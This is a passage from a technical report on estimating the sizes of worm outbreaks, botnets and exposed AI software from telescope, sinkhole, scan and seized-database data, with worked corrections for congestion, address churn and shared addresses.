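This is the capacity of a common type of network link. The infected hosts are unlikely to have been scanning at exactly the rate that would fill it, so the peak probably reflects the link's capacity rather than the worm's total scanning rate. The telescope also stopped recording temporarily about two minutes and 40 seconds into the outbreak, as scanning approached its maximum.

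Two programming mistakes in Slammer's random number generator confined each infected host to a fixed cycle of addresses, which could leave out entire blocks of 65,536. A host whose cycle missed all the monitored networks could scan indefinitely without appearing in the data. Moore and colleagues therefore call their count of 74,856 addresses a lower bound. A 2003 CAIDA presentation estimated about 100,000 hosts and also described that figure as conservative.

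This fault affects the packet estimate much less. Hosts started from different random values, and the chance of entering a cycle was proportional to the cycle's length. Across many hosts, every address should therefore receive about the same number of probes, even though no single host probes them all.

### Reconstructing Witty host by host

Witty, released in March 2004, attacked firewall products made by Internet Security Systems and infected more than 12,000 machines in 75 minutes. Like Slammer, it sent itself in single UDP packets as fast as a host's connection allowed. Researchers later worked out how many packets individual hosts had sent, including those that never reached a telescope.

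Kumar, Paxson and Weaver (2005), in *Exploiting Underlying Structure for Detailed Reconstruction of an Internet-scale Event*, did this by recovering the state of each host's random number generator. The generator calculated each 32-bit number from the previous one:

next = (214,013 × current + 2,531,011) mod 2^32

Each packet used four consecutive numbers from the generator. The first 16 bits of the first and second formed the target address, the first 16 bits of the third formed the port, and the fourth set the packet's length. A telescope therefore recorded half of the first number, and the researchers tried all 65,536 possible values for the other half. Only one value produced the rest of the address and the port, so they could recover the generator's full state from a single packet.

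From there they could run the generator forward until it produced the next packet that the telescope received from the same host. Dividing the number of steps by four gives the number of packets the host sent in between. If two packets arrived one second apart and the generator advanced 40,000 steps, the host sent 10,000 packets, of which a /8 telescope would receive about 39 on average. This calculation doesn't use p or assume that any of the other packets arrived. Estimates from the CAIDA and Wisconsin telescopes agreed closely for about 99% of the hosts that both recorded.

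Kumar and colleagues then compared each host's true speed with the usual estimate, the packets received multiplied by 256. During the first ten minutes, the two matched for the hosts with the best connections. Later, the estimate was only about 70% of the true speed, even for those hosts. From about 800 seconds into the outbreak, CAIDA's telescope was receiving roughly 11,000 Witty packets a second, or 95 megabits, which nearly filled its link of 100 megabits a second. It was losing about 30% of the packets that would otherwise have arrived.

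The researchers compared how much traffic the CAIDA and Wisconsin telescopes had received from fast hosts in 900 Internet domains, after correcting for each telescope's own full links. The results agreed to within 5% for only 29 domains. CAIDA's were higher for 423 and Wisconsin's for 448. CAIDA's telescope was on a high-speed academic network, so it lost fewer packets from American universities, while Wisconsin's had better routes from many commercial networks. When an outbreak is large enough to overload the Internet's main links, both the location and the size of a telescope affect its measurements.

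The reconstruction also showed that ordinary scanning couldn't have infected some of the sources. Because of how Witty combined its random numbers, it never generated 10% of IPv4 addresses and generated another 10% twice as often as the rest. Both groups were scattered fairly evenly, so they hardly affected a large telescope's share of the traffic. But 404 of the 12,451 infected addresses were ones that Witty never generated. Some were probably on a target list that the attacker had prepared. Such a list would also explain why 110 machines at one American military site began scanning within ten seconds of the worm's release, much sooner than random scanning could have found them. A logistic curve fitted to those first seconds would greatly overstate how fast the worm spread by scanning.

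### Correcting for congestion

The generator method requires the worm's code and a simple generator. Wei and Mirkovic developed a more general correction, which assumes that each host scans at a constant speed and that congestion causes most of the losses. It has four steps:

1. Find the time when the number of sources stops growing exponentially, which was about 400 seconds into the Witty outbreak. Treat this as the start of serious congestion.
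2. For each host seen before then, take its packet rate at the telescope as its normal rate. If the rate later falls, the ratio of the new rate to the old one is the share of its packets that still get through.
3. For a host that appears later, use the share from an early host whose packets should follow the same route. If there isn't one, use the average of all early hosts.
4. Divide each host's packet rate by its share, add up the results and scale them to the whole Internet.

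Wei and Mirkovic's method raised the estimate of Witty's scanning rate at the end of the 75 minutes from 3 million probes a second to 10 million. A 2004 CAIDA presentation put the worm's peak at 11 million. Kumar and colleagues estimated about 4 million, but they corrected only for packets lost because the telescope's link was full. Wei and Mirkovic also corrected for packets lost before reaching the link, so their figure probably measures the probes that hosts sent, and Kumar and colleagues' the probes that reached the link.

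Congestion had much less effect on the number of hosts. The telescope had recorded 11,326 hosts with more than 20 packets each, and the correction raised this to 11,516, an increase of under 2%. A host is counted if even one of its packets gets through. If it sends five packets a second towards the telescope and the network drops 80% of them, it still has a 67% chance of being counted within one second. Slammer's faulty generator had the opposite effect, since it could hide whole hosts while leaving the overall rate of probes nearly correct.

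Wei and Mirkovic's estimates of host speeds were close to those that Kumar and colleagues had reconstructed, whereas simple scaling had underestimated the speeds by a factor of 100 to 1,000. The method is less accurate for slow hosts, whose packets may reach the telescope only occasionally. It uses the highest rate found for each host, so a chance cluster of packets can make a slow host look fast. These hosts sent at most 3% of the packets, so the effect on the total was small.

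### Conficker and the missing addresses

Conficker, which appeared in November 2008, spread partly by scanning port 445, used for Windows file sharing. UCSD's telescope normally recorded 1,000 to 2,000 addresses an hour scanning that port. CAIDA's *Conficker/Conflicker/Downadup as seen from the UCSD Network Telescope* reports that the number rose on 21 November along the S-shaped curve that a logistic model predicts. It reached 114,911 an hour that afternoon.

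CAIDA had no reliable fingerprint for Conficker's scans. Its strictest filter removed 80% of the traffic on port 445, which was too much to be correct given how sharply that traffic had just risen. A simpler approach is to subtract the pre-outbreak level, which was less than 2% of the new count, so its exact value made little difference. Subtraction works for a sudden outbreak but not for one that grows slowly over months while other scanning also changes.

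A probable fault in Conficker's random number generator kept two of the 32 address bits constant, so its random scans could reach only a quarter of all addresses. In the sample of traffic that CAIDA published, the second and fourth numbers of every target address are below 128. If that holds for all the random scans, the effect depends on the size of the telescope:

| Telescope | Share it can receive | Packets, compared with uniform scanning |
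|---|---|---|
| A whole /8 | a quarter of its addresses | the expected number |
| A /16 whose second number is below 128 | half of its addresses | twice the expected number |
| A /16 whose second number is 128 or above | none | none |

The addresses that Conficker does scan each receive four times as many probes as they would from uniform scanning. In a /8, these extra probes offset the missing probes to addresses it never scans, but a researcher with a single /16 would conclude either that Conficker was twice its real size or that it didn't exist.

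The same fault helped CAIDA determine how the worm was spreading. Conficker's random scans could have reached about 25% of the addresses that were scanning port 445 before the outbreak, the share expected by chance. Between 01:30 and 05:00 on 21 November, the share rose above 70%, which suggests that random scanning caused most of the early infections. The share later fell as the worm also spread in other ways, including by scanning nearby networks, but it stayed well above 25%. A comparison with sinkhole records suggested that the telescope missed many infected hosts.

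Conficker, which spread through port 445, came to dominate the telescopes' traffic. Wustrow and colleagues found that this port received 7.2% of the TCP packets at one mostly unused /8 in February 2008 and 83.1% two years later. In early 2010, they also compared that block with three newly announced /8s for a week each, and the new blocks received between 19% less and 28% more scanning traffic. The assumption that every block gets an equal share was therefore roughly correct for blocks this large, but far less precise than the calculations suggest.

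### A scan visible only in the number of sources

In February 2011, the Sality botnet used about 3 million addresses to scan the whole IPv4 space for Internet telephone servers. Dainotti, King and Claffy (2012) report in *Analysis of Internet-wide Probing using Darknets* that the scan lasted 12 days and sent about 20 million probes to UCSD's /8 telescope, or about seven per source. They noticed it by accident while studying an Internet shutdown in Egypt.

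The botnet's controller designed the scan to attract little attention. Different hosts probed different addresses, new hosts kept replacing old ones, and the first number of the target address changed fastest, so successive probes went to distant networks. A network with 256 addresses received less than one probe an hour. Even at UCSD, normal variation in packet traffic to the telephone port hid the scan. It was obvious only in the number of different sources per hour, which a few busy machines can't inflate as they can a packet total.

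That worked because few hosts normally scan the telephone port. UCSD was recording about 25,000 sources an hour on the main web port and 96,000 on port 445. Dainotti and colleagues warn that a similar scan of those ports could go unnoticed.

Multiplying the 20 million packets by 256 gives about 5 billion probes, which is sensible because it is slightly more than one for every IPv4 address. Scaling the number of sources is harder because the hosts divided a list of targets among themselves, while the detection formula assumes that each host chooses its targets independently. If every host had sent the same number of probes at random, an average of seven packets per host at the telescope would mean that it missed only about 0.1% of the hosts. But hosts were constantly joining and leaving, so some probably sent far fewer probes, and 3 million is more likely to be a minimum for the number of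 addresses.

### Mirai and later botnets

For Mirai, researchers had both a large telescope and a reliable fingerprint. Merit's telescope still had 4.7 million addresses in 2016. Mirai saved time by copying each target's address into the packet's sequence number, a 32-bit field that is normally random. An ordinary packet has a one in 4.3 billion chance of matching, so Antonakakis and colleagues expected about 86 accidental matches in seven months of data. They found 116.2 billion matching packets.

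The scanning traffic came from 55.4 million addresses. To limit the effect of address churn, the team counted the hosts actively scanning at the start of each hour. A host counted if it sent an estimated five or more packets a second, and it dropped out of the count after 20 minutes without a packet.

The count reached 834 devices within a minute of the botnet's appearance on 1 August 2016, 11,000 within ten minutes and 64,500 within 20 hours. The researchers give an early doubling time of about 75 minutes, longer than Code-Red's. This rate can apply to only part of the period, because the count doubled only about two and a half times between the ten-minute and 20-hour marks.

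In September, the infected population settled at 200,000 to 300,000. It rose to a peak of 600,000 in late November, after a new variant began to exploit a flaw in home routers, and fell to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017. A logistic model with a fixed number of vulnerable hosts can't produce a second rise like this. The new exploit added a different group of machines to the vulnerable population, and some Internet providers then seem to have acted to remove the infections.

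Mirai's code contained a list of 340.2 million addresses to skip. The telescope wasn't among them, so its share of the probes was slightly higher than its size suggests:

4.7 million / (4,295 million − 340 million) ≈ 1/841

Without the exclusion list, the chance of a probe reaching the telescope would have been 1/914. Antonakakis and colleagues allowed for the list when they estimated scanning speeds, and found that most hosts sent less than 250 bytes a second. That is about six minimum-size packets a second, close to the cut-off of five, so the hourly counts may miss many slower devices. Hosts may also have paused scanning to carry out attacks or guess passwords.

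Repeating the method at Merit would now be difficult because the telescope has lost about 90% of its 2016 addresses, leaving 476,000. A Mirai host sending five packets a second had less than a one in 1,000 chance of sending nothing to the old telescope for 20 minutes, but the chance is about one in two with the smaller telescope. Many active hosts would seem to stop and start again, and the hourly count would be far too low unless researchers allowed longer gaps, during which more hosts would change addresses.

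Some recent botnets of household devices are also much harder to count this way because they don't depend on random scanning. *Scanning the Scanners* points out that telescopes miss scans aimed at particular networks or at machines already known to be in use. The estimate of 1.8 million devices for Kimwolf, three times Mirai's hourly peak, came from a sinkhole rather than a telescope and includes some devices that were switched off. A device in such a botnet appears at a telescope only if its controller also orders it to scan widely, and the number seen there has no fixed relation to the number infected.

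## Converting addresses into machines and checking the count

Telescopes and sinkholes record addresses, from which researchers must estimate the number of machines. An address count over a few minutes is usually somewhat low because machines that share an address are counted as one. Over a month, this is outweighed by machines changing addresses and being counted more than once, so the count is nearly always much too high.

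In an early measurement of churn, Moore and colleagues recorded two million addresses spreading the Code-Red worm between 2 and 16 August 2001, but never more than 143,000 in any ten minutes. Part of the gap arose because people switched their machines off. The count rose at about 8 a.m. local time and fell in the evening, which suggests that many of the infected servers were office PCs.

To isolate the effect of churn, Moore and colleagues examined each subnet, a block of neighbouring addresses. They compared the number of infected addresses over the two weeks with the largest number active in any two hours. In some subnets the two numbers were equal, so the machines there had apparently kept their addresses. In a much larger group of subnets, the two-week total was up to 15 times the two-hour maximum. They concluded that address counts do not accurately measure a worm's spread over periods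 longer than 24 hours.

They had less success identifying addresses shared by several infected machines. Such an address should send more probes than an address with one infected machine, but machines and connections varied so much in speed that only the most extreme cases stood out. The July data contained 390 addresses from a range reserved for private networks, which suggests that the worm had also infected machines that the telescope couldn't normally detect.

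### Torpig's unique identifiers

Researchers could measure both errors directly in Torpig, a botnet that stole banking details and passwords from Windows PCs. Each infected PC calculated the name of its command server from the date, and the controllers didn't register all the names in advance. In January 2009, a research team registered the names for three upcoming weeks and set up a sinkhole, which ran for ten days before the controllers changed the calculation. The sinkhole sent a valid reply, because otherwise the PCs would have moved on to a backup name that the controllers held.

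Every message to the sinkhole included an identifier, which Torpig normally calculated from the model and serial number of the PC's hard disk. The identifier therefore stayed the same when the PC restarted or changed address. In 2,079 cases, messages with the same identifier gave conflicting details, such as different versions of Windows, so the team counted distinct combinations of identifier and details. This gave 182,914 machines. The team subtracted 40 that looked like the virtual machines researchers use to study malware, and 74 that had sent requests Torpig would never send. The remaining 182,800 PCs had connected from 1,247,642 addresses.

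The ratio of addresses to PCs varied greatly between countries:

| Country | Addresses in ten days | Infected PCs | Addresses per PC |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 158,209 | 54,627 | 2.9 |
| Italy | 383,077 | 46,508 | 8.2 |
| Germany | 325,816 | 24,413 | 13.3 |
| Netherlands | 4,073 | 2,331 | 1.7 |
| All countries | 1,247,642 | 182,800 | 6.8 |

The United States had the most infected PCs, but ranking these countries by addresses would have put it third and Italy first. One PC used 694 addresses in the ten days.

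The length of the counting window mattered just as much. In an average hour, there were only 1.3% fewer PCs than addresses, because each PC contacted the sinkhole every 20 minutes and few changed address within an hour. Over a day, the address count was 36.5% too high, so Code-Red's 24-hour limit was too long for an accurate count. The sinkhole recorded about 180,000 addresses on an average day, which is close to the number of PCs it found over the whole ten days. The two figures were close by coincidence, because the overcount each day was about equal to the number of PCs that did not contact the sinkhole that day.

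Address sharing also had a large effect where it occurred. The team found 9,336 infected PCs on private networks behind 2,753 public addresses, more than three per address. Over ten days, churn far outweighed this effect, but sharing could easily have been the larger error in a one-hour count.

### Short windows and identifiers

The simplest correction is to count addresses over a short window, which assumes that every active machine makes contact within it. PCs infected with Torpig did, but a machine that scans slowly may not reach a small telescope in time. A short window also misses machines that are off at that time of day. Researchers can partly correct for this by finding the peak count in each network separately and adding the peaks together.

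Identifiers avoid the problem of churn if they are unique and permanent, as Torpig's nearly were, but many are not. Mirai's and Hajime's change when a device restarts. Storm, a peer-to-peer botnet of the late 2000s, had a bug in the code that generated its identifiers. Most botnets have no identifier that an outsider can read.

### Correcting for each network's churn

Without identifiers, researchers can still correct a count taken over a long period if they know how often each network reassigns its addresses. Böck and colleagues' estimator, CARDCount, uses this method.

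Suppose a machine gets a new address every d days and researchers watch for T days. An address overlaps the window if the machine received it at any time from d days before the window opened until the window closed, a span of d + T days. The machine receives one address every d days, so the expected number of addresses in the window is

addresses per machine = (d + T) / d

With daily changes and a one-week window, this gives eight addresses. The number is eight rather than seven because the window will usually open and close partway through an address's life. Turning the formula around gives

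machines ≈ addresses × d / (d + T)

Address lifetimes vary within a real network, so CARDCount calculates d / (d + T) for each lifetime measured there and multiplies the network's address count by the average of these values. It then adds the results for all networks.

The lifetimes come from RIPE Atlas, a project that had placed more than 10,000 small measurement devices with volunteers by 2018. Once an hour, each device queries a server that returns the address the request came from. About two thirds of Deutsche Telekom's addresses lasted 24 hours, while Bell Canada's had no regular lifetime. The Torpig figures for Germany fit this pattern reasonably well. Daily address changes would give 11 addresses per PC in ten days, and the sinkhole recorded 13.

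The devices also have permanent identifiers, so Böck and colleagues could treat them as a botnet of known size. They tested CARDCount against the older methods, first with the full data and then with each device visible in a randomly chosen 30% of hours. The table gives each estimate divided by the true number of devices.

| Method | 1 day | 7 days | 28 days | 1 day, 30% visible | 7 days, 30% visible | About a month, 30% visible |
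|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All addresses in the window | 1.14 | 2.06 | 5.12 | 1.10 | 1.98 | 4.96 |
| Most addresses active at once | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Sum of each network's busiest moment | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| CARDCount | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The busiest-moment methods work best for machines that are always on and visible, but they fail badly when the observer misses most of the machines at any given time. CARDCount needs to record each address only once, so gaps hardly affect it. It also tolerates small errors in address lifetimes. Changing every lifetime by two hours made little difference, but adding a day or subtracting half a day moved the estimate outside its stated margin of error.

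The test leaves out turnover among infected machines, an important feature of botnets. A device visible in a random 30% of hours will almost certainly appear every day, whereas an owner may clean an infected camera for good while the malware infects another one elsewhere. Böck and colleagues point out that if seven machines are each infected for one day, at seven different addresses, CARDCount will count them as roughly one machine, and they recommend treating its results as a lower bound. The stated margins of error don't allow for this turnover, which may be large for Mirai, since earlier research found that most of its infections lasted only a few hours.

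### A worked example

Böck and colleagues applied the estimator to 28 days of Hajime data from February and March 2018, using the 36 networks for which they had enough Atlas devices. A simplified version of the calculation, in which every address lasts eight days, comes close to their results:

| Window | Addresses | d / (d + T) | Machines, simplified | Machines, CARDCount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
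| 1 day (average) | 4,592 | 8/9 | 4,082 | 4,108 |
| 7 days (average) | 11,290 | 8/15 | 6,021 | 5,930 |
| 28 days | 33,496 | 8/36 | 7,444 | 7,269 |

The correction cuts the monthly count by more than three quarters, but the result is still much higher than the daily estimate. About 4,100 machines were active on an average day, and at least 7,300 were infected at some point in the four weeks. The researchers attribute the difference to turnover.

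However, the address counts would also fit a population of 3,520 machines that stayed infected all month and changed address every 3.3 days. Those machines would have produced about 4,590 addresses in a day, 11,000 in a week and 33,400 in 28 days. New infections and new addresses both make the total rise steadily, so distinguishing them requires separate evidence about address lifetimes.

Böck and colleagues looked for that evidence in Hajime's identifiers. If a bot appears at address A, then B, then C, its contact times show roughly how long it held B. In the seven networks with enough such cases, the average lifetimes differed from the Atlas figures by 8.6 hours. This supports the higher estimate, though the comparison left out long lifetimes because bots rarely kept one identifier long enough to measure them.

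The result also can't be scaled up to the whole botnet. The 36 networks contained only 1.5% of the 2.25 million Hajime addresses recorded in those weeks. Applying the ratio from those networks to all 2.25 million addresses would give about 490,000 machines, whereas Herwig and colleagues had typically found about 40,000 bots in any 20 minutes. Turnover and switched-off machines would explain some of the difference, but addresses outside the 36 networks probably also changed much faster. Atlas had the most devices in Europe and North America, and most of Hajime's bots were elsewhere. For networks without good data, Böck and colleagues recommend using the count from the busiest moment.

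The CARDCount paper describes its method as 51.6% more accurate than the best older method for Hajime over 28 days, and 69.1% more accurate for Mirai. These percentages are the gaps between the two methods' estimates. Nobody knows the true size of either botnet, so treating the gaps as gains in accuracy assumes that CARDCount is right.

### Shared addresses and proxy networks

None of these corrections accounts for machines hidden behind a shared address. In the Hajime data, Böck and colleagues found that 9.5% of addresses had at some point hosted two or more bots at once. They could tell because one bot's identifier reappeared at an address after another's had been seen there. For botnets without identifiers, they know of no general way to count the machines behind one address.

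Some Internet providers make machines harder to count by putting many customers behind a common pool of addresses, an arrangement called carrier-grade NAT. A single machine may then use several addresses within minutes, while each address also serves other machines. Böck and colleagues removed the address blocks where Mirai identifiers showed this pattern, which cut their sample from 40,609 addresses to 37,389.

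Residential proxy services, which rent out the connections of household devices, also make it harder to count machines by address. Krebs on Security (2026), the site of the journalist Brian Krebs, gives an example of how Kimwolf exploited them. A guest joins a household's Wi-Fi with a phone that contains a hidden proxy program. Kimwolf's operators rent the phone's connection, use it to reach the home network from inside, and infect a photo frame and a TV box. When the guest leaves, the household has two infected devices behind one address, and the phone takes its proxy program to another address.

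An address that sends attack traffic may therefore have several infected machines behind it, or only a proxy program relaying traffic from a customer elsewhere. These cases are hard to distinguish from telescope or honeypot data. Adding up the proxy services' own figures doesn't help either, because several services may sell access to the same devices. Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026) describes a botnet called XCPE, whose software made each box's address available through multiple services.

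### Checking against sinkholes and seized databases

Every correction depends on assumptions, so researchers look for a second count that doesn't depend on the same ones. A sinkhole is a good check on a telescope because infected machines contact it whether or not they scan.

The Torpig sinkhole had unusually good coverage, which was harder to achieve for Conficker. Later versions of Conficker generated 50,000 possible command-server names a day. Registering them all at the usual 2009 prices would have cost between $91 million and $183 million a year, so defenders needed help from the companies that run the domain name system. Early estimates of Conficker's size, based on address counts, ranged from one million to ten million machines. When a botnet lasts for years, the total number of addresses seen keeps rising even while the number of infected machines falls. To follow the trend, researchers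 have to compare periods of equal length and confirm that the sinkhole still controls the same share of the names.

Kimwolf illustrates the second condition. The daily count at XLab's sinkhole fell from its peak of 1.83 million addresses to around 200,000 after the operators replaced the list of command servers in the malware. Most of the TV boxes were still infected but no longer contacted XLab.

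Sality had no central server to replace, so defenders had to use its peer-to-peer network to disrupt it. Martin (2026) reports in *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* that the security company CrowdStrike and its partners cut off more than 15,000 infected computers. The UCSD telescope recorded about 3 million Sality addresses over 12 days in 2011. The botnet has almost certainly shrunk since then, but not necessarily by a factor of 200, because the earlier figure counts addresses rather than computers.

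Police sometimes obtain a better record of infections by seizing the criminals' own database, which doesn't depend on a telescope or sinkhole. When the FBI disrupted the Qakbot botnet in August 2023, it acquired a database that listed more than 700,000 infections since July 2019, according to Shadowserver. Another database, for the password-stealing program Rhadamanthys, listed more than 525,000 infections between March and November 2025. These totals are the closest available measure of how many hosts were ever infected.

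The operators' databases still need interpreting. Qakbot's total works out at about 14,000 infections a month and Rhadamanthys's at about 60,000, although Rhadamanthys's database was smaller. Neither total shows how many machines were infected when the police acted. A database may also list a machine twice if the malware infected it twice, include researchers' test machines, or lack records that the operators deleted.

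If two lists identify machines reliably, their overlap can be used to estimate how many machines are on neither. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. Suppose a sinkhole records 60,000 infected machines, a seized database lists 40,000, and 24,000 are on both. The sinkhole has found 60% of the machines in the database. If it also found 60% of all the others, the total is

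60,000 × 40,000 / 24,000 = 100,000

This works only if being on one list doesn't affect a machine's chance of being on the other. If machines that are always running are likely to appear on both lists, the estimate will be too low. If the lists cover different versions of the malware, the overlap will be small and the estimate much too high.

### Rival counts of Kimwolf

Abu Rajab and colleagues separated a botnet's footprint from its live population and compared several ways of measuring the size of botnets that took orders through chat channels. One was to query a network's name server to see whether anyone had recently looked up the command server. This shows whether the network has any infected machines, but not how many. Another was to join the chat channel and record its members' nicknames, which gave too high a count. They suggested combining several independent measurements.

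Two companies estimated the size of Kimwolf around the end of 2025. XLab used a sinkhole and estimated more than 1.8 million devices. Synthient followed Kimwolf through the services that sold access to infected devices, and recorded about 12 million addresses a week. Synthient's *A Broken System Fueling Botnets* puts the number of devices well above 2 million, but doesn't explain how the company converted addresses into devices.

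The churn formula gives a rough check on both. XLab's three daily counts average 1.56 million addresses, and the three days together had 2.7 million. If the same boxes had connected on all three days, these counts would imply about one million boxes, each changing address every 1.75 days. At that rate, Synthient's weekly total would come from about 2.4 million devices:

12,000,000 × 1.75 / (1.75 + 7) = 2,400,000

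Synthient's estimate is therefore plausible, and XLab's sinkhole may have reached less than half of the botnet, which would make sense because it covered only one of several domains. But different boxes probably connected on different days, especially after the 4 December takedown sent more of them to XLab. If so, addresses lasted longer than 1.75 days and both of these figures are too low.

The companies' lists of countries differ more than their totals. Synthient names Vietnam first among the countries with many infections, but Vietnam isn't among XLab's top 15, so XLab found at most 1.39% of the infected devices there. The companies observed either different parts of the botnet or different stages of its growth. The similar totals are therefore weaker confirmation than they seem, and the whole botnet may have been larger than either company estimated.

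Attack records show a lower figure. XLab reports that a cloud provider counted 450,000 addresses in an attack on 23 November in which Kimwolf took part. Both figures can be correct, since a controller need not use every device and many would have been switched off.

American authorities later said that four botnets, including Kimwolf and the related Aisuru, had together compromised more than 3 million devices by March 2026, according to SecurityWeek's *Aisuru and Kimwolf DDoS Botnets Disrupted in International Operation*. Krebs on Security (2025) had put Aisuru alone at 700,000 or more, while Cloudflare, which defends websites against DDoS attacks, had put it in the millions. XLab found that the same scripts had installed Aisuru and Kimwolf on the same devices, so adding the botnets' separate totals would count some devices twice. XLab also thinks that Kimwolf carried out some of the attacks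 that Cloudflare attributed to Aisuru. The evidence supports a figure of about 2 million for Kimwolf at the end of 2025, but it could easily be wrong by half a million or more.

### How reliably each method measures each quantity

The ratings below are rough judgements. "Good" means the error is usually less than about a quarter if the stated condition holds, "fair" means the result may be wrong by a factor of two, and "poor" means the error may be larger. A dash means the method doesn't measure the quantity. All the ratings for infected hosts assume that address sharing is limited and that researchers can recognise the malware, which they could not do in the Eleven11bot scan.

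| Quantity | Scan | Telescope | Honeypot | Sinkhole | Seized database |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed hosts | Good on common IPv4 ports | – | – | – | – |
| Vulnerable hosts | Fair if replies reveal the software version | Poor; only from a random worm's growth curve | – | – | – |
| Hosts infected at one moment | Poor, except for some peer-to-peer botnets | Fair for fast, random scanners | Poor; a minimum | Good if all hosts report often | Fair if it logs every contact |
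| Hosts active in a day | Poor, except for some peer-to-peer botnets | Fair for random scanners | Poor; a minimum | Good with identifiers, fair without | Fair if it logs every contact |
| Hosts ever infected | Poor; misses cleaned machines | Poor; churn builds up | Poor; a minimum | Poor unless it ran from the start and has identifiers | Good for the period it covers |
| Distinct addresses seen | Exact for its own records | Exact, apart from forged senders | Exact for its own records | Exact for its own records | Exact if it stores addresses |

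## Counting AI software that answers a scan

Scans count exposed hosts better than infected ones, and nearly all the published figures for AI software on the open Internet are counts of exposed hosts. The broadest count comes from Censys's annual report for 2026, which found AI-related software at 164,088 IP addresses in October 2025 and 267,915 in July 2026, a rise of 63%, according to *The internet’s attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026).

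The total covers 44 products, many of which aren't agents. The largest, n8n, accounts for 113,926 hosts, or 43% of the July figure. People use n8n to link programs so that an event in one triggers an action in another. A language model can make some of the decisions in a workflow, but many n8n workflows don't use one, such as a workflow that copies orders from a web shop into a spreadsheet. A scan can detect n8n on a host, but not whether its workflows use a model.

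*Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026) gives two more figures from the same report. About 77,000 of the n8n servers ran versions with at least one recently disclosed critical flaw. Sabin notes that the data don't establish whether an attacker could exploit them, so they are vulnerable hosts at most. Censys also found more than 54,000 control panels for OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own machines.

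OpenClaw had no control panel until 5 January 2026, so it contributed nothing to the October 2025 total. If the July total includes all 54,000 panels, each at its own address, they make up about half of the increase. The 63% rise would then be due as much to the sudden popularity of one program as to the growth of AI software in general. Other products grew at very different rates over the same nine months. Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, grew by 169%, and LiteLLM, which passes requests on to several companies' models, grew by 97%.

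Those two rates come from a preview of the report, in which Censys (2026) counted about 183,000 addresses in October 2025 and 294,000 nine months later, for 43 products. The final report covers one more product, yet both its totals are about a tenth lower. Between the two publications, Censys removed some hosts from its count of industrial control systems because they probably weren't real devices, and it may have cleaned up the AI data too. The growth rate barely changed, from 61% in the preview to 63% in the final report, so it seems more reliable than either total.

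### Model servers, tool servers and hacking tools

Ollama is a free program that runs language models on a user's own computer and answers requests from other programs. It is set up by default for use on the same machine, but many owners have opened it to the Internet. A study by the security company SentinelOne and Censys, which SecurityWeek covered in early 2026, found about 175,000 exposed Ollama hosts, some of them on home and telecom networks. SentinelOne described these hosts as "persistent enough in specific tiers and locations" to be measurable, which implies that many others came and went. The 175,000 is therefore closer to a footprint than to the number of servers an outsider could use at any moment.

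An Ollama server supplies a model, but an agent also needs a harness, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions and runs it in a loop. An article on the site of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, reports that about 48% of the exposed systems were set up for tool-calling, in which the model replies with a request such as "read this file" and the harness carries it out. A model set up this way could drive an agent, but the setting doesn't show that one is running, and if one is, its harness may be on another machine.

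The model may also run on a different machine from the one that answers the scan. Intelligibberish's *AI Security Roundup* (2026) reports that 518 of the Ollama servers found by the security company Intruder were passing requests to paid models hosted by other companies. Intruder had assembled a million targets, partly by searching public logs of encryption certificates for names that people typically give AI services. This finds AI services efficiently but misses servers without such names, so the proportions in Intruder's results may not hold for the whole Internet.

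The tools that agents use can also be exposed to the internet. Many of them use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI applications to connect to outside data and programs. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026) counted 12,520 MCP services at 8,758 addresses on 28 April 2026. By 6 May the number of servers had passed 21,000. Most of that increase probably came from Censys finding servers that were already running, since it had only started looking for MCP on 24 April. The number of agents can't be worked out from these counts, because one agent may use a dozen servers and a single server may have hundreds of agents as clients or none.

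Exposed hacking tools are a smaller group, but closer to the agents that worry security researchers. *ARTEX* (Lake, 2026) reports that Censys detected 1,465 hosts with exposed copies of ARTEX, an open-source framework in which a language model carries out penetration tests, the practice attacks that companies commission to find their own weaknesses. Several hostile groups have been linked to its use. *Shadowserver Finds 4,000+ Exposed AI Hacking Tool Instances* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports a later count in November of about 4,200 exposed instances of AI hacking tools worldwide, which may overlap with the Censys count.

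### How OpenClaw came to have 900, 30,000 and 500,000 instances

OpenClaw is the clearest example of how counts of one program can disagree. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a program that runs continuously on the user's machine, takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp, and carries them out by running commands, changing files and contacting other services. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 as Clawdbot, renamed it Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and settled on OpenClaw two or three days later. Its control panel is a web page, normally on port 18789.

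The figure of 900 dates from 23 January. Xcitium's *ClawdBot Security Flaw Exposes 900+ AI Gateways Worldwide* (2026) traces it to the researcher Jamieson O'Reilly, who searched Shodan for pages titled "Clawdbot Control" and found more than 900. The search showed that the panels were reachable, but not whether a stranger could use them. The University of Hong Kong's security alert, *Hundreds of Exposed Clawdbot Gateways Leave API Keys and Private Chats Vulnerable*, nevertheless described them as "900+ unauthenticated instances". According to HackingPassion, O'Reilly later found more than 1,800 panels, eight of which were completely open. Even if he checked only some of the 1,800, the confirmed number of open panels was far below 900.

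The figure of 30,000 comes from the security company Bitsight. Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, explains that the company's routine scans had found almost 1,000 instances between the start of the year and 27 January, which fits O'Reilly's first count. Bitsight then built a special probe for port 18789 and ran it across the whole Internet every day until 8 February. Together, the daily scans found more than 30,000 distinct instances. Users were constantly starting and stopping test servers during those two weeks, so fewer than that total were online on any one day.

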